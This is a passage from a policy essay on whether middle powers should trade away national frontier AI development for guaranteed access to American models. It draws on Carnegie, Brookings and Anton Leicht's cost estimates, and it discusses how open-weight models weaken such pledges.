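No foreign government had given anything up for access to Mythos, so the US government did not break a bargain. But any state considering such a bargain now knows that the US government can end its access within hours, for reasons unrelated to that state. The state may not see the order, since the US government had not published this one when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) analysed it.

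A simple calculation shows what the state has to weigh. Suppose it can normally buy American models whether or not it builds its own. Its own model then helps mainly when that access fails, and even then it could use the best open-weight model instead. Building is worthwhile if:

*q* × (*D* − *O*) > *C*

Here *q* is the share of time that access is cut off, *D* is the yearly value of the state's own model during a cut-off, *O* is the yearly value of the best open-weight model, and *C* is the yearly cost of the national programme.

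Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, or 5% of a year. Suppose a programme costs $3 billion a year and *q* is 5%. The state's own model would then have to be worth $60 billion a year more than the open one. If the state expects to lose access half the time, the required difference falls to $6 billion a year. The formula leaves out jobs, prestige and military secrecy, which governments also care about. Still, it suggests that one short interruption is a weak reason to build, though a state that seriously fears longer ones could have a strong case.

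A promise of access gives a state a reason to sign only if it makes *q* smaller for signatories than for everyone else. In June, forgoing frontier AI would have made no difference, because the order treated every foreign country alike and Fable returned to countries both with and without national programmes.

Congress could make the promise firmer by limiting when the executive branch may suspend a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) says that until Congress acts, American developers' main products can be suspended with little warning. Foreign states can also give companies more to lose from a cut-off. Forethought suggests that these states host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access, use so much AI that the companies cannot afford to lose them as customers, and invest in the companies. An American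 order would still bind a company that ran its models in, say, Canada, but the company would have more reason to fight it.

An agreement that also limited the United States and China would offer middle powers a different benefit, a pause at the frontier. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy writer Anton Leicht notes that states in a weak position for an AI-driven economy may have an incentive to slow AI down. These states would gain from a pause even if nobody gave them access to anything. If Washington then broke the agreement, they could resume their own work, although they would have lost time. A bargain that bound only middle powers would keep them behind while the leaders moved further ahead.

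### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of access, and so the incentive to accept, also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort the possibilities by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones. The incentives in the last column are inferences from those two variables, not Carnegie's own conclusions.

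| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Incentive to give up frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Strong if the state trusts the promise of access, weak if it does not |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Weak for the sake of access, which cheap models largely replace; stronger if the pledge also restrains others |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Fairly strong, with time to negotiate and test the promise |
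| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little to gain, but also little to give up |

A bargain is hardest to make in Chokepoint World, a scenario in which a company or small group builds systems that others cannot copy, because the leaders have learned to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. American security agencies then push to limit who may use the best models. Other states want access more than ever but have less reason to believe they will keep it.

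Late 2026 looks most like this scenario, though only in part. Progress is fast, and recent tests show a large gap between the best closed and open models. But the open models still seem to be months behind, and the leaders have not managed to stop others from learning from their models. The gap could also shrink if there is a market correction, which Chatham House thinks might shift competition towards cheaper open-source models and help smaller AI industries gain ground.

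A state that expects slow progress and a small gap might sign readily, then regret it if a large gap opened. It would probably insist on a review every year or two, or on a right to leave if its access failed.

Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to seek leverage in the supply chain, which they think is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. If South Korea and the Netherlands follow this advice, they will be able to demand more in return for any pledge to forgo frontier AI and will be better able to make the other side keep its commitments. An agreement with them might therefore last longer than one with Canada or India.

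### The case for pooling

Brookings argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that several together could keep a real choice between suppliers. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which governments would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each controls how it uses the results.

Japan would bring robotics and decades of factory data, South Korea would provide memory chips and language models, and Europe would offer money and a large market. Brookings proposes starting small, with a few governments and companies funding a joint project around Noetra and committing to buy what it produces.

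The project would mostly avoid competing with general-purpose chatbots, because anyone can get strong Chinese open-weight models for almost nothing. It would focus on hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where buyers care who controls the system and which country's laws apply to it.

Brookings estimates that even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. Existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" have up to €10 billion in public money and should attract at least €20 billion more from investors. Five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone.

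Brookings therefore puts more hope in public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and firm orders from them would give companies a reason to invest. Airbus, the European aircraft maker, succeeded with launch orders and a company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither a product nor much capital, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

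Brookings expects Washington to resist, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences or by using security ties to discourage members. It also concedes that its measures would not close the gap in frontier compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models.

### Leicht's price for real sovereignty

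Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most efforts at AI sovereignty are far too small to work. In February, Leicht and Ball argued in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers should compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. After the June order, Leicht worked out in *The Moonshot* (2026) what it would take to build frontier AI.

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
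|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, with secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting or taking over computers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
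| **Total** | **About $500 billion** |

Leicht says the figures could be far off and is confident only in their order of magnitude. The chips would have roughly ten times the computing power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. The total cost would be $125 billion a year, two and a half times what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. If things went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch.

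Leicht calls anything less "sovereignty theatre", and directs the argument especially at "fast followers", companies like Mistral that stay some months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models, and a country's wealth or safety depends on having them, a follower's model is not good enough. The follower would also find it harder to keep up, because it could no longer study the leaders' models or train on their outputs. If Washington leaves access open, a country can import the best models instead of paying to build its own.

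This argument is strong for the extreme cases, but it doesn't cover the case where access usually works and sometimes fails. A European bank that lost Fable for 18 days could have switched to a Chinese open-weight model, so this case is a stronger reason to keep a fallback ready than to build one.

Leicht does not expect governments to pay for the full project either: "In the real world, none of this will happen." For now, Leicht would prefer that they negotiate for access and attract American investment. By this reasoning, many middle powers could give up frontier development without losing anything they would have funded.

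### If states build together

A pledge not to train frontier models at home would not stop a state from contributing to a joint project abroad. Canada, for example, could keep such a pledge while paying for a training run in France and the electricity for another in Australia. A useful pledge would therefore also have to cover money, data centres and staff provided to foreign projects.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea seem less likely to join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security. Canada's pledge to forgo frontier AI looked nearly worthless in the comparison of single states, but as a founder of a $500 billion project, Canada would have something to give up.

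The Netherlands would become especially important. Leicht expects Washington to stop the project from buying chips, and proposes a "coercion shield" in which the members would respond by withholding chip-printing machines and raw materials, and memory too if East Asian countries had joined. This threat would be much weaker without the Dutch, so someone who wanted to prevent the project might need to persuade only a few governments.

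Washington would have good reason to approach these states one at a time. Leicht gives the example of offering Britain large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls if it stayed out. That would in effect be a nonproliferation bargain. To prevent such defections, Leicht suggests that members irreversibly commit most of their money and infrastructure at the start. Any offer to stay out would have to come before then.

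A coalition could also negotiate as a group. If nine states each pledged separately to forgo frontier AI, each might get only a revocable promise of access in return. A bloc that could credibly build a frontier model, and could interrupt the supply of chipmaking equipment, might be able to demand limits on the American and Chinese developers too. But it might have to spend much of the $500 billion before its threat to build a model was credible, and its members would then be reluctant to stop.

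### Why open-weight models weaken a pledge

If a state pledged only to build no new frontier AI models, it could still download someone else's. If South Korea signed such a pledge, it could run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers the same day and have a better general-purpose model than any Korean company is known to have made. It could then improve the model for particular tasks, since further training can cost as little as it did for R1.

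Open models make the pledge easier to sign, because a state that signs gives up less if it can still use capable AI. For the same reason, its pledge gives others less protection. The Austrian institute oiip argues that states other than the United States and China can get sufficient AI without developing it at the frontier, because open models have repeatedly come close to the best closed ones within months. It adds that this equalises access only "for now".

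The US government might offer more for a promise not to publish model weights than for a promise not to train models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht considered how it would react if its allies released an open model four months behind the frontier. Terrorists and hostile states would get every dangerous capability four months after American developers did. Those developers would also have only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it.

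Such a request would affect France more than any other middle power, because many of Mistral's customers want copies of its models that no government can switch off. But Mistral's best open-weight model scores well below that of China's Moonshot, so a French promise not to publish model weights would do little to contain dangerous capabilities unless China made the same promise.
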